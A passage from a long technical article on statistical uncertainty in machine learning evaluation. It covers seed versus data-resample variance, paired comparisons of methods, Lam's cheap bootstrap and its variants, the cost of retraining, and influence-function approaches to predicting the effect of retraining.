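| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

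Someone who resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear improvement. The improvement was clear across the 25 seeds for these 60 occupations, but it might not have been for a different 60 occupations.

Unlike new seeds, resamples of one training list are not independent of each other, so the multi-bootstrap does not apply to them in the same way. If the original list is unusually good, most of its resamples will be too, and averaging over more of them won't remove that luck. The variance of 0.117 calculated earlier for the average of the ten runs covers only the luck of which resamples and seeds were drawn. The standard bootstrap argument is that the spread among resamples estimates how far the original list's result may lie from the average over all lists. The calculation therefore has to include the list variance in full, without dividing it by the number of resamples.

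| What the interval is for | Variance | Half-width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One further run, pooled | 1.141 | 2.1 |
| One further run, interaction counted once | 0.891 | 1.9 |
| Method average, from many resamples of one list | 0.479 + 0.20 = 0.679 | 1.6 |
| Method average, from ten fresh lists with one seed each | 0.069 + 0.20 = 0.269 | 1.0 |

The third row may be too conservative. If changing the list affects training mostly as a new seed does, some of the original list's chance effect will average out over the resamples.

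Bouthillier and colleagues give a general formula for averaging k runs that have something in common. If single runs have variance V and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV

The second term approaches ρV as k grows, so the variance of the average never falls below ρV. They measured the effect by keeping the hyperparameters from one search and training up to 100 times. When they changed only the initial weights, averaging many runs was at best about as precise as averaging two runs that each had their own search. When they changed everything except the hyperparameters, including the data split, the average was as precise as one over 2 to 100 runs with their own searches, depending on the task. Training 100 times after one search took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own search.

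### Where to centre the interval

Systems trained on resamples are usually slightly weaker than one trained on the full list. If the method scores 90.6% when trained on the full list, an interval centred on 90.0% is about 0.6 points too low for someone who will train on a full-length list of distinct examples. There are two simple ways to move the interval up.

| Method | Interval | Centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
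| No change | 87.9 to 92.1 | 90.0 |
| Shift by the gap | 88.5 to 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Reverse percentile interval | 89.1 to 93.3 | 91.2 |

The reverse percentile interval reflects the original interval around the full-list score, so it moves the centre by twice the gap. Hesterberg explains that a percentile interval needs this double correction when the statistic is biased, because the original estimate contains the bias once and the resampled estimates contain it twice. Here, the full-list score is an unbiased estimate of what the method achieves with a list of that length, and the gap arises only because the resamples contain fewer different examples. Hesterberg also warns that bootstrap estimates of bias can be wrong for statistics that depend on the sample size as well as on the distribution of the data, such as a method's score. A single shift is therefore the better choice, since the reverse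 percentile interval is closer to an interval for the method's performance with a much longer list.

*Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2020) proposes the same kind of shift for medical models that researchers fit and score on the same patients. Those scores are too high, so the shift goes downwards. Noma and colleagues point out that the resulting interval can be too narrow, because the size of the shift is an estimate. In the example above, the gap of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.57 if the researcher trained only once on the full list, so there may be no real gap. Five runs on the full list would reduce the standard error to about 0.40.

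Their alternative is a two-stage bootstrap, which resamples each resample to estimate a separate correction for it. This accounts for the uncertainty in the shift, but 2,000 draws at both stages would require fitting four million models. That may be feasible for a small regression, but not for a neural network. Each second-stage list would also contain only about 47% of the original examples.

Without a separate test set, the researcher has to combine scores from the training examples with out-of-bootstrap scores. The 0.632 method, which Noma and colleagues also cover, gives the training score a weight of 0.368 and the out-of-bootstrap score a weight of 0.632. This works badly for a model that memorises its training list. If it scores 100% on the training examples and 90% on those left out, the combined estimate is 93.7%. The 0.632+ method reduces the weight on the training score when the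 model overfits, but with two equally common classes it still gives 93.2%. For neural networks, it is safer to train a few times on the full list and use a separate test set.

### Comparing two methods

One method can be better than another even if their pooled intervals overlap. Much of the spread comes from lists and test items that affect both methods in the same way, and this part cancels out of the difference in scores if both methods use the same lists and items. To compare the methods, the researcher trains both on each resample, scores both systems on the same test draws, and pools the differences.

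Suppose a rival, method B, trains on the same five resamples with two seeds each. These are the invented average accuracies for each resample.

| Resample | Method A | Method B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 89.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 0.6 |

Method A is ahead by 0.6 points on average. If both methods have a seed variance of 0.212, and exactly one of the two systems is right on 240 of the 2,000 test items, the variance of the difference between single runs is as follows.

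| Source | Different lists and test items | Same lists and test items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Seeds | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Test items | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Total | 2.33 | 1.06 |
| Half-width | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |

Sharing the resamples removes nearly all of the list variance here, because resamples that are bad for A are also bad for B. It would remove less if one method were unusually sensitive to outliers. The seed variance stays the same, since a seed that helps one method is no more likely to help the other. The interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 2.6, so one more comparison could easily put B ahead.

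Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend pairing, but their appendix overstates its benefit because it gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as the sum of the two standard deviations. For independent runs, the variances add, so if two methods each have a standard deviation of 1.07, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.5, not 2.1.

Pairing by seed works when one method starts from the other's trained model. Sellam and colleagues further trained each of their 25 BERT models on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped. The measure of gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 across the modified ones, so the two groups overlapped. But bias fell in most of the individual models, and the paired multi-bootstrap gave an average reduction of 0.162 with a p-value of 0.001.

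Results also vary because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this *prediction noise* from the *data noise* that comes from using a limited set of questions, and shows that the two variances add up to the total. Paired comparison, which tests models on the same questions, mainly reduces the data noise. According to the paper, it can detect differences several times smaller.

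### The probability that one method beats the other

An average difference of 0.6 points doesn't tell a user how often method A would come out ahead. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating this directly, as P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B when both run on the same randomly chosen data split. The estimate is the share of paired runs that A wins. The researcher then bootstraps the pairs to get an interval for this share, and concludes that A is better if two conditions hold:

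- The lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.
- The upper end is above 0.75, so the data are compatible with an advantage large enough to matter.

The threshold of 0.75 is a convention that they chose because it separated noise from typical published improvements in their five tasks. The second condition can be met even when the best estimate is below 75%. For example, if A wins 20 of 29 pairs, or 69%, the interval runs from about 52% to 86%, and the rule favours A.

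They tested the rule on simulated scores, using the variances from their experiments and 50 data splits for each method. A false positive means a criterion favoured A when the methods were equally good, and a false negative means it missed an advantage of at least 0.75.

| Criterion | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between single runs | about 10% | about 75% |
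| Difference between averages over 50 splits | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages does poorly because of the cutoff, even though averaging 50 runs should help. To imitate common practice, Bouthillier and colleagues required A to lead by about two standard deviations of a single run, the typical size of a published improvement. If scores are normally distributed, a method with that lead wins about 92% of the time. The cutoff therefore misses most methods that win between 75% and 92% of the time, however precisely the researcher measures the averages. Bouthillier and colleagues identify the cutoff as the main problem, and a t-test on the averages would avoid it. The table is strong evidence against comparing single runs, but it doesn't show that comparing averages is a poor method in itself.

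To detect a probability of 0.75 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, they calculate that the rule needs at least 29 runs of each method. Detecting 0.55 would take more than 700. Their formula is for a test that compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting only the wins within pairs uses less of the data, and the usual calculation for such counts gives about 38 pairs for 0.75.

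With very few pairs, the bootstrap interval can wrongly show no uncertainty. In the example above, A had the higher average on all five resamples. Every bootstrap draw from five wins also contains five wins, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and A counts as better under the rule. If the two methods were equally good, A would still win all five about 3% of the time. With only three resamples, A would win all three about 12% of the time, and the interval would be the same. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this kind of interval only for probabilities below 0.95.

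P(A > B) also depends on the size of the test set. If single differences are roughly normal with an average of 0.6 and a variance of 1.06, A wins about 72% of the time, just under the threshold. A test set ten times as large would cut the test variance of the difference from 0.60 to 0.06 and raise the probability to about 80%, with no change to either method.

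## The cost of retraining and how few resamples can suffice

Comparing two methods on five resamples with two seeds each took 20 training runs in the invented example. The general formula is

cost = resamples × seeds × methods × tuning trials × cost of one run

The number of tuning trials is 1 if the researcher keeps the hyperparameters fixed. A separate 200-trial search for every run multiplies the number of training runs by 200. If the two seeds on a resample share one search, each of the two methods needs 200 trials and two final runs on each of the five resamples, for a total of 2,020 runs.

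### Three cases

Whether repeated retraining is affordable depends mostly on the cost of one run. The table gives rough calculations for a graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) processed. Actual speeds and prices vary by a factor of a few, but the differences between the rows are much larger.

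| What the researcher trains | One run | 5 runs | 1,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier on a language model's stored activations, 10,000 examples | about a second | 5 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 20 minutes, $1 | $5 | $1,000 |
| Full pretraining, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 processor-hours, $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $1.5 billion |

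Activations are the values a model computes internally while it processes a text. A researcher can run the language model over each text once and save the activations, and each resample is then a selection of saved rows. The classifier trained on these rows is usually a logistic regression, which hardly depends on the seed, so one run per resample is enough, and thousands of resamples are practical.

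Even so, researchers often leave such classifiers fixed. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), which tests image encoders, bootstraps its test observations 10,000 times but doesn't refit its probe heads, the small classifiers trained on top of the encoders. It correctly states that its intervals are conditional on those heads. Small classifiers usually take little compute to refit, so many studies of this kind could remove that condition.

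Linear models are not always this quick to fit. In *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation*, Lam and Liu (2023) fitted a regression with 9,000 coefficients, and each fit took about four minutes on a small rented machine. A thousand fits would have taken almost three days.

Five to a few dozen resamples are often practical for fine-tuning. Training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 100 million tokens would cost about $90 per run, or $1,800 for 20 resamples. But the base model stays the same in every run, so the interval doesn't measure how the result would change with a different one. The base model can matter, since most of the seed variance in Higuchi and colleagues' speech experiments came from the encoder that the language model was built on.

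Almost no one can afford to bootstrap a full pretraining run. Training the largest models takes hundreds of times as much computation as training the one in the table, so one more run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers can pretrain small models repeatedly, as Sellam and colleagues did with 25 copies of BERT, but results may vary more or less among small models than among large ones.

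### Tuning once

Repeated tuning is often the largest factor in the formula, so it is the first thing to reduce. If each of k runs has its own search with T trials, the researcher trains about k × T times. Sharing one search across all the runs reduces that to about k + T. Bouthillier and colleagues used this approach to cut the time for 100 runs from 1,070 hours to 21.

Reusing the hyperparameters from one search makes the estimate worse in two ways. Hyperparameters that suit the list and seed used in the search may not suit others, which biases the average. The runs also all depend on the same search, so their scores are correlated. By the earlier formula for correlated runs, the variance of their average never falls below ρV, which is the variance of an average over 1/ρ runs with a separate search each. Bouthillier and colleagues' best averages had the same variance as averages over 2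 to 100 such runs, which corresponds to a ρ between about 0.5 and 0.01. When they changed only the data split, the equivalent number of runs was between 2 and 10.

A second search can therefore be a better use of computing time than more final runs. Suppose each search takes 200 trials and the budget is 420 training runs. The researcher can do one search and 220 final runs, or two searches with ten final runs each. Without the bias, the same formula gives these variances.

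| Correlation ρ | One search, 220 runs | Two searches, 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50V | 0.28V |
| 0.1 | 0.10V | 0.10V |
| 0.01 | 0.01V | 0.05V |

When Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons between methods, the rule based on the probability that one method outperforms the other had similar error rates whether it used the estimates that take less compute or the ones that take more.

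### Why percentile intervals need many resamples

In 1993, Efron and fellow statistician Robert Tibshirani suggested 200 resamples, or as few as 25, for estimating a standard error, and 1,000 for a confidence interval. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, because computing has become cheap and two people who analyse the same data shouldn't get different answers by chance.

A standard error needs fewer resamples than a 95% percentile interval because every score contributes to it, while the interval depends on the few scores near its ends. With r resamples and roughly normal scores, the standard error's relative error is about 1/√(2r), or 14% for 25 resamples and 5% for 200. The expected number of scores below the 2.5th percentile is 25 with 1,000 resamples but only 0.25 with ten. Hesterberg calculates that about 15,000 resamples are needed for a 95% chance that the share of the bootstrap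 distribution below the interval's lower end is between 2.25% and 2.75%.

With very few resamples, the percentile interval is little more than the range from the lowest score to the highest, and this range is too narrow. Suppose the true value differs from the full-list score by a random amount, and that each resample's score differs from the full-list score by an independent amount with the same symmetric distribution. The true value is then equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all B + 1 values. It falls between the lowest and highest of the B resample scores with probability

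(B − 1)/(B + 1)

This is 33% for two resamples, 67% for five and 82% for ten, and it reaches 95% only with 39. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, found nearly the same figures in a simulation that estimated a quantile from 100 observations. The 95% percentile interval contained the true value 32% of the time with two resamples, 69% with five and 80% with ten.

### The cheap bootstrap

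Lam proposes an interval that works with very few resamples. The researcher trains once on the full list and once on each of B resamples. If θ is the full-list score and θ₁ to θ_B are the resample scores, the interval is

θ ± t × S, with S² = (1/B) Σ (θ_b − θ)²

S² is the mean squared difference between the resample scores and the full-list score. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with B degrees of freedom. Statisticians normally use this distribution to account for estimating a standard deviation from a small sample.

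Suppose a run on the full list scores 90.6, and runs on five resamples score 90.1, 88.6, 91.0, 89.2 and 90.0, the first-seed scores from the earlier example separating seeds from data. The differences from 90.6 are −0.5, −2.0, 0.4, −1.4 and −0.6. Their squares add up to 6.73, so S² is 1.346 and S is 1.16. With five degrees of freedom, t is 2.57, and the half-width is 2.98. The interval runs from 87.6 to 93.6.

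The usual bootstrap draws many resamples to find the spread of the score precisely. Lam instead treats the spread as unknown and cancels it out. If the list is long enough, the full-list score misses the true value by σZ₀, where σ is the unknown spread and Z₀ is a standard normal variable. Each resample score differs from the full-list score by σZ_b, with the same σ and an independent Z_b. Dividing the error by S gives

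Z₀ / √((Z₁² + … + Z_B²)/B)

This no longer contains σ and follows the t-distribution with B degrees of freedom by definition. Lam proves that, for any fixed number of resamples, the coverage approaches 95% as the list grows. In the simulation where percentile intervals did badly, the cheap bootstrap's intervals covered the true value 92% to 94% of the time, even with one resample.

Using few resamples makes the interval wider. The third column shows Lam's calculation of how much wider it is, on average, than with unlimited resamples.

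| Resamples | Multiplier t | Extra width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.71 | 417% |
| 2 | 4.30 | 95% |
| 3 | 3.18 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.57 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.23 | 11% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 5% |

One resample is rarely useful in practice. If the only resample were the one that scored 90.1, the interval's half-width in the example would be 6.4 points. If it were the one that scored 88.6, the half-width would be 25.4 points, and the upper end of the interval would be an accuracy of 116%. Going from one resample to five makes a large difference, while going from 10 to 20 makes little.

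The five systems in the example share a test set, so the interval leaves out test variance. To include it, the researcher can score each retrained system on its own bootstrap draw of the test items before calculating S. To compare two methods, the researcher can train both on the same resamples and apply the same formula to the differences between their scores.

### When the assumptions fail

Lam's proof assumes that the full-list score is approximately normal around the true value, with no important bias, and that the resample scores vary around the full-list score in the same way. These assumptions hold for many statistics that change smoothly with the data. Lam and Liu extended the result to problems with many dimensions, proving that a few resamples are enough for smooth functions of averages as long as the number of dimensions grows more slowly than the number of examples. Neural networks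 often have more parameters than training examples, and neither paper proves that the networks' test scores meet the conditions.

A few resamples are not enough when training sometimes fails. If one run in ten fails, five resamples contain no failure 59% of the time, and S then does not reflect the most important source of variation.

Resample scores may also fall mostly below the full-list score instead of scattering evenly around it. This tends to happen when a system is already close to the best its method can produce, because most changes to the training list will then make it worse. In the example, four of the five resample scores were lower.

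Seed noise makes the interval too wide. In the earlier example, list variance was 0.479 and seed variance was 0.212, so a single full-list score has a variance of 0.691. The difference between a resample score and the full-list score contains the noise of two seeds, so its variance is 0.479 + 2 × 0.212 = 0.903. The resulting interval is about 14% too wide on average. The full-list run's seed also affects all five differences, so they are not independent.

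The interval widens further because training on resamples gives lower scores. The five resample scores average 89.78, 0.82 below the full-list score. The square of this gap is 0.67, which is half of S² (1.346). Some of the gap may come from a lucky seed in the full-list run, and some from training on only 63% of the examples, but S counts all of it as random variation.

Lam gives a version for noisy computations that avoids most of this. It measures the spread of the resample scores around their own average, divides by B − 1 instead of B, and uses t with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval is still centred on the full-list score, but a constant gap between the resample scores and that score doesn't affect its width. For the five scores, the variance is 0.842, the standard deviation is 0.92 and t is 2.78, so the half-width falls from 2.98 to 2.55.

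The full-list score must be averaged over at least as many seeds as each resample's score. If it uses fewer, Lam's formula multiplies the half-width by the square root of the number of seeds per resample divided by the number for the full list. Averaging two seeds on each of the five resamples gives a variance of 0.585 and a half-width of 2.1, but only if the full-list score of 90.6 is also an average over two seeds. If it comes from one run, the half-width is 3.0, and the extra runs on the resamples make the interval wider. Lam's proof for this version assumes averages over many seeds, so with one or two seeds it is an approximation that works best when seed noise is roughly normal.

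### Variants of the cheap bootstrap

Lam also describes a version with shorter resamples. If each contains s examples drawn from a list of n, the half-width is t × √(s/n) × S. Training on resamples a tenth as long takes about a tenth as much computation, and √(s/n) is then 0.32. Shorter resamples are risky for a method that still improves with more data, because systems trained on a tenth of the list may be much weaker than one trained on all of it, and S would again include that gap as if it were random variation.

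Two extensions from 2026 address other problems. He, Lam and Yan (2026), in *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap*, aim for more accurate coverage on short lists. They replace the multiplier from the t-distribution with one estimated from the data:

1. Draw many outer resamples, and fit the model to each.
2. Draw about five inner resamples from each outer resample, and fit the model to those too.
3. For each outer resample, divide the difference between its score and the full-list score by the S of its inner resamples.
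4. Use the percentiles of these ratios in place of t.

With n examples, the coverage error of the usual two-sided interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n. He and colleagues prove that the error of theirs shrinks in proportion to 1/n². With 1,000 outer resamples, their method takes about 6,000 fits, compared with about 201,000 if each outer resample had 200 inner ones. Six thousand fits would take under two hours for the classifier on stored activations, but that is too many for most fine-tuning. The proof also requires smoothness conditions that a neural network's accuracy may not meet.

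RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, apply the cheap bootstrap to bagged models. Bootstrapping a bagged model normally takes a lot of computation, because every resample needs a whole new set of base models. They show that a few resamples suffice if the number of base models grows faster than n/k, where n is the number of training examples and k is the number that each base model trains on, and if k grows more slowly than the fourth root of n. For 10,000 examples, the fourth root is only 10, and the trees in a random forest usually train on far more examples than that. These conditions concern growth rates, so they don't set exact limits for a given dataset, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a few resamples suffice for a forest trained in the usual way.

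### Bootstrapping a cross-validation score

A researcher without a separate test set may want to bootstrap a whole cross-validation procedure. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual advice of at least 400 resamples, with about 200 random splits of each to average out the variation between splits. This takes about 80,000 training runs.

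Their shortcut uses 20 splits per resample, which reduces the total to 8,000 runs. To remove the remaining split noise, they treat each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the resample and an effect of the split. They then subtract the variance due to splits, just as seed variance was subtracted from the variance of the resample means in the earlier example.

With a further step, 500 runs are enough (20 resamples with 25 splits each). The variance estimate is uncertain with so few resamples, so Cai and colleagues measure this uncertainty by resampling the 20 sets of scores, which needs no more training, and then use a multiplier larger than 1.96. They tested this on a linear regression with 90 observations, of which 80 were used for training. The table shows how often intervals meant to have 95% coverage contained the method's average error.

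| Design | Training runs | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 resamples, 20 splits | 8,000 | 93.3% |
| 20 resamples, 25 splits, usual multiplier | 500 | 89.8% |
| 20 resamples, 25 splits, larger multiplier | 500 | 98.4% |

The larger multiplier made the intervals 11% to 37% wider, depending on the size of the training part. At $1 per run, 500 fine-tuning runs would cost $500, which is affordable for small models.

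Cai and colleagues also correct for two problems with resamples. When they resampled before splitting, the duplicates made the measured error too low by 0.8 standard deviations, so they split first and then apply the bootstrap weights. Because a resample contains fewer distinct examples, they also make the training part larger and multiply the variance by (n − 0.368m)/n, where m is the size of the training part. When 80 of 90 observations are used for training, this factor reduces the variance by about a third.

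With a separate test set, the whole list is available for training, and the same formula would multiply list variance by 0.632, reducing it from 0.479 to 0.303 in the running example. Cai and colleagues tested the correction only for cross-validation, where it slightly overcorrected in the example above, so it is safer to report the variance both with and without the correction.

### Four trainings for a very wide network

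Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, remove the effect of the initial weights instead of averaging it out. They train one network on the data as usual. They then train a second network from the same initial weights, replacing every label with the average output of untrained networks, which is zero under a common way of drawing the weights. The second network's output is the initial weights' contribution, and subtracting it from the first network's output leaves a prediction that doesn't depend on those weights.

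Four trainings are enough for a cheap bootstrap interval, two on the full training list and two on a single resample. Another option is to split the list in half and train two networks on each half. Both versions have one degree of freedom, so the t multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.71.

The subtraction is exact only under strong assumptions. The network must be so wide that it behaves like a linear model during training. It must also train to convergence with a squared loss, using all the examples at every step, so that the initial weights are the only source of randomness. The interval is for the predicted value at one input and can't be applied directly to accuracy, because subtracting one network's output from another's doesn't subtract their accuracies.

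Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated regressions with 128 to 1,024 examples and hidden layers of up to about 33,000 units. Across 16 settings, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 100% of trials. Each setting had only 100 trials, so these figures are uncertain by a few points. With two, four or eight input variables, the corrected prediction had a lower average error than an ensemble of five networks, although it needed only two training runs instead of five. These results are encouraging for small regression problems, but the experiments don't include anything like a fine-tuned language model.

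### Dividing a fixed budget between resamples and seeds

For an interval around the full-list score, more resamples usually help more than more seeds. Suppose the researcher can afford 12 runs and uses two of them on the full list. With the variances from the running example, and measuring the spread around the resamples' own average, the expected half-widths are:

| Runs on resamples | Total runs | Expected half-width |
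| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 resamples, 2 seeds each | 12 | 2.0 |
| 10 resamples, 1 seed each | 12 | 1.8 |
| 20 resamples, 1 seed each | 22 | 1.7 |

Unlimited resamples would reduce the half-width only to about 1.6. After ten resamples, the rest of the budget may be better spent on a larger test set or a second hyperparameter search.

Separating list variance from seed variance requires at least two seeds per resample. Cai and colleagues derive, for their splits, that the best number of runs per resample is roughly the variance within resamples divided by the variance between them, and the same rule works for seeds. This number doesn't depend on the total number of runs, so any extra runs should go to more resamples. In their linear regression, the ratio was about 20. In the running example it is 0.212/0.479, or 0.44, so the minimum of two seeds is best. With 20 runs, ten resamples with two seeds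 each estimate the list variance with a standard error of 0.28, compared with 0.38 for five resamples with four seeds each.

More seeds are worthwhile when seed variance is much larger than list variance. If the list variance is 0.1 and the seed variance is 0.6, the rule gives six seeds per resample. With 60 runs, ten resamples with six seeds each give a standard error of 0.10, and 30 resamples with two seeds each give 0.13. The researcher rarely knows the ratio of the variances in advance, and a pilot with five resamples estimates it badly. Two seeds per resample is a sensible default because it is the best choice when list variance is larger than seed variance, and it raises the standard error by only about a third in this example.

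## Predicting the effect of retraining without doing it

The cheap bootstrap still needs a new training run for every resample. An older technique takes one trained system and uses calculus to estimate how it would have differed with slightly different training data.

### A resample as a set of weights

Give each training example a weight, the number of times it counts in training. On the full list every weight is 1. In a resample, an example has weight 0 if the draw missed it, 1 if it came up once, 2 if it came up twice, and so on. Retraining on the resample then means minimising

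L(θ, w) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The approximation takes four steps:

1. Let gᵢ be the gradient of ℓᵢ, its slope with respect to each parameter. At the minimum for the full list, the gradients add up to zero.
2. Changing the weights adds (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)gᵢ to the average gradient, so the old parameters are no longer at a minimum.
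3. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δθ changes the average gradient by about HΔθ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the average loss curves.
4. The new minimum is where these two changes cancel:

Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹ × (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)gᵢ

Everything on the right-hand side except the weights comes from the system already trained. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) point out that after H is inverted once, each further resample requires only a matrix multiplication. The name "infinitesimal jackknife" dates from the 1970s.

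For a score that changes smoothly with the parameters, the predicted change is Σ (wᵢ − 1)Iᵢ. Here Iᵢ is the influence of example i on the score, which equals −1/n times the score's own gradient times H⁻¹gᵢ. The variance then needs no resamples at all. Bootstrap weights each have variance 1 − 1/n, and any two have covariance −1/n. As *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) shows in a Bayesian setting, the variance of the linear prediction over all possible resamples is exactly

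Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)²

where Ī is the average influence.

### Two cases to check by hand

For a mean, the loss is ½(θ − xᵢ)², the gradient is θ − xᵢ and H is 1. The formula therefore gives (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)(xᵢ − x̄), which is the exact change in the mean. For the values 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives a variance of 2/9, the same as listing all 27 possible draws gives.

A regression slope shows the error. Fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2). The slope is 1, and the residuals rᵢ are 1, 1 and −1. The predicted and actual changes in slope are

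predicted: Σ wᵢxᵢrᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

actual: Σ wᵢxᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢxᵢ²

The prediction keeps the curvature of the full list in the denominator, although the resample has a different curvature.

| Weights of the three points | Predicted change | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0 | +0.29 | +0.67 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| 3, 0, 0 | +0.21 | +1.00 |
| 0, 0, 3 | −0.64 | −0.33 |

Over all 27 draws, the predicted standard deviation is 0.27 and the actual one is 0.36. The predicted changes are also skewed in the opposite direction from the actual ones. With 100 copies of each point, the two standard deviations would differ by less than 1%.

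Giordano and colleagues prove a general version of this. If reweighting shifts the average gradient and average curvature by at most δ, the linear formula's error in the parameters is at most a constant times δ². For bootstrap weights, δ usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the error shrinks faster than the change the formula approximates. Their experiments test cross-validation, not the bootstrap. They note that the linear formula with bootstrap weights is equivalent to an ordinary normal approximation, so it misses any skew that actual resampling would show. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019) add further terms in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* to recover some of that skew.

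Accuracy is a problem for the formula because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the number of right answers the same, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. The simplest solution is to use the average test loss instead. In *The Implicit Delta Method*, Kallus and McInerney (2022) add a small multiple λ of the score to the log-likelihood (the quantity that training maximises), refit once, and divide the resulting change in the score by λ. This estimates the score's variance, and it remains valid for a count such as accuracy as long as the count's expected value is smooth. Their proof assumes that the model is correctly specified and that training finds its best fit.

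### Why deep networks strain the formula

A deep network rarely meets the conditions in the derivation. Training usually stops before the gradients add up to zero, and the loss is flat in some directions in parameter space, so H has no inverse. In a gene-clustering problem with about 39,000 parameters, Giordano and colleagues found that the approximation was poor when the optimiser stopped early, where gradients were still large. H was manageable there only because most of its entries were zero. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

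The formula estimates a small shift in the current solution, but retraining with a new seed may lead to an entirely different one.

A resample also changes the weights a lot, with about 63% of them differing from 1. Its distance from the full list, measured as the square root of Σ (wᵢ − 1)², is about ten times that of a list with a random 1% of examples removed, and more than twice that of a list with 20% removed. A linear approximation gets worse with distance, so good results on small removals don't guarantee good results on resamples.

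### Early tests on removing examples

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the formula into modern machine learning. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the formula's predictions closely matched the effect of actually removing one example and retraining. For deep networks, however, *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, cites several studies in which the predictions correlated poorly with the effects of real removals, especially in larger and deeper networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or continued from the trained parameters.

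Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the formula closely predicts what happens if the existing network becomes worse on the removed example while its weights and other predictions stay close to what they were. This differs from the effect of retraining without the example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) names two assumptions as large sources of the remaining error: that retraining starts from the final parameters and that training has converged.

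Datamodels, which Ilyas and others proposed in 2022, do not use the Hessian. The researcher trains many systems on random subsets of the training data, then fits a regression that predicts a system's output from which examples its subset contained. The researcher can use this regression to answer many later questions about particular examples. The method saves no computation for a researcher who wants only the spread of a score, because that spread can be measured directly from the systems trained to fit the regression.

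Researchers now mostly judge prediction methods by the *linear datamodeling score*. They retrain on random subsets of the training data and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Because rank correlation ignores scale, a method that predicted every change at a tenth of its true size would still score 1, even though its estimate of the spread would be ten times too small.

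Seed noise also lowers the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the ratio λ of seed variance to the variance from changing the subset, for a network's output on single test items. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2. With R seeds per subset, seed noise multiplies the correlation by 1/√(1 + λ/R), so even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.48 on the image classifier with one seed, and 0.77 with five. Noise in the retrained systems, as well as the formula, may have caused some of the early failures.

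### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the seed, so that only the training list can change the result. It also doesn't need the Hessian or the assumption that training ends at a minimum. Training is a sequence of small updates, each of which depends on the example weights. The method goes backwards through every update and adds up each weight's effect on the final output. This gives the exact slope of the output with respect to the weights, and the only approximation left is to assume that the output follows that slope in a straight line as the weights change.

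They removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual losses on individual test items. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted changes were also about the right size, which matters for estimating the spread of results. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the training data, up to 20%.

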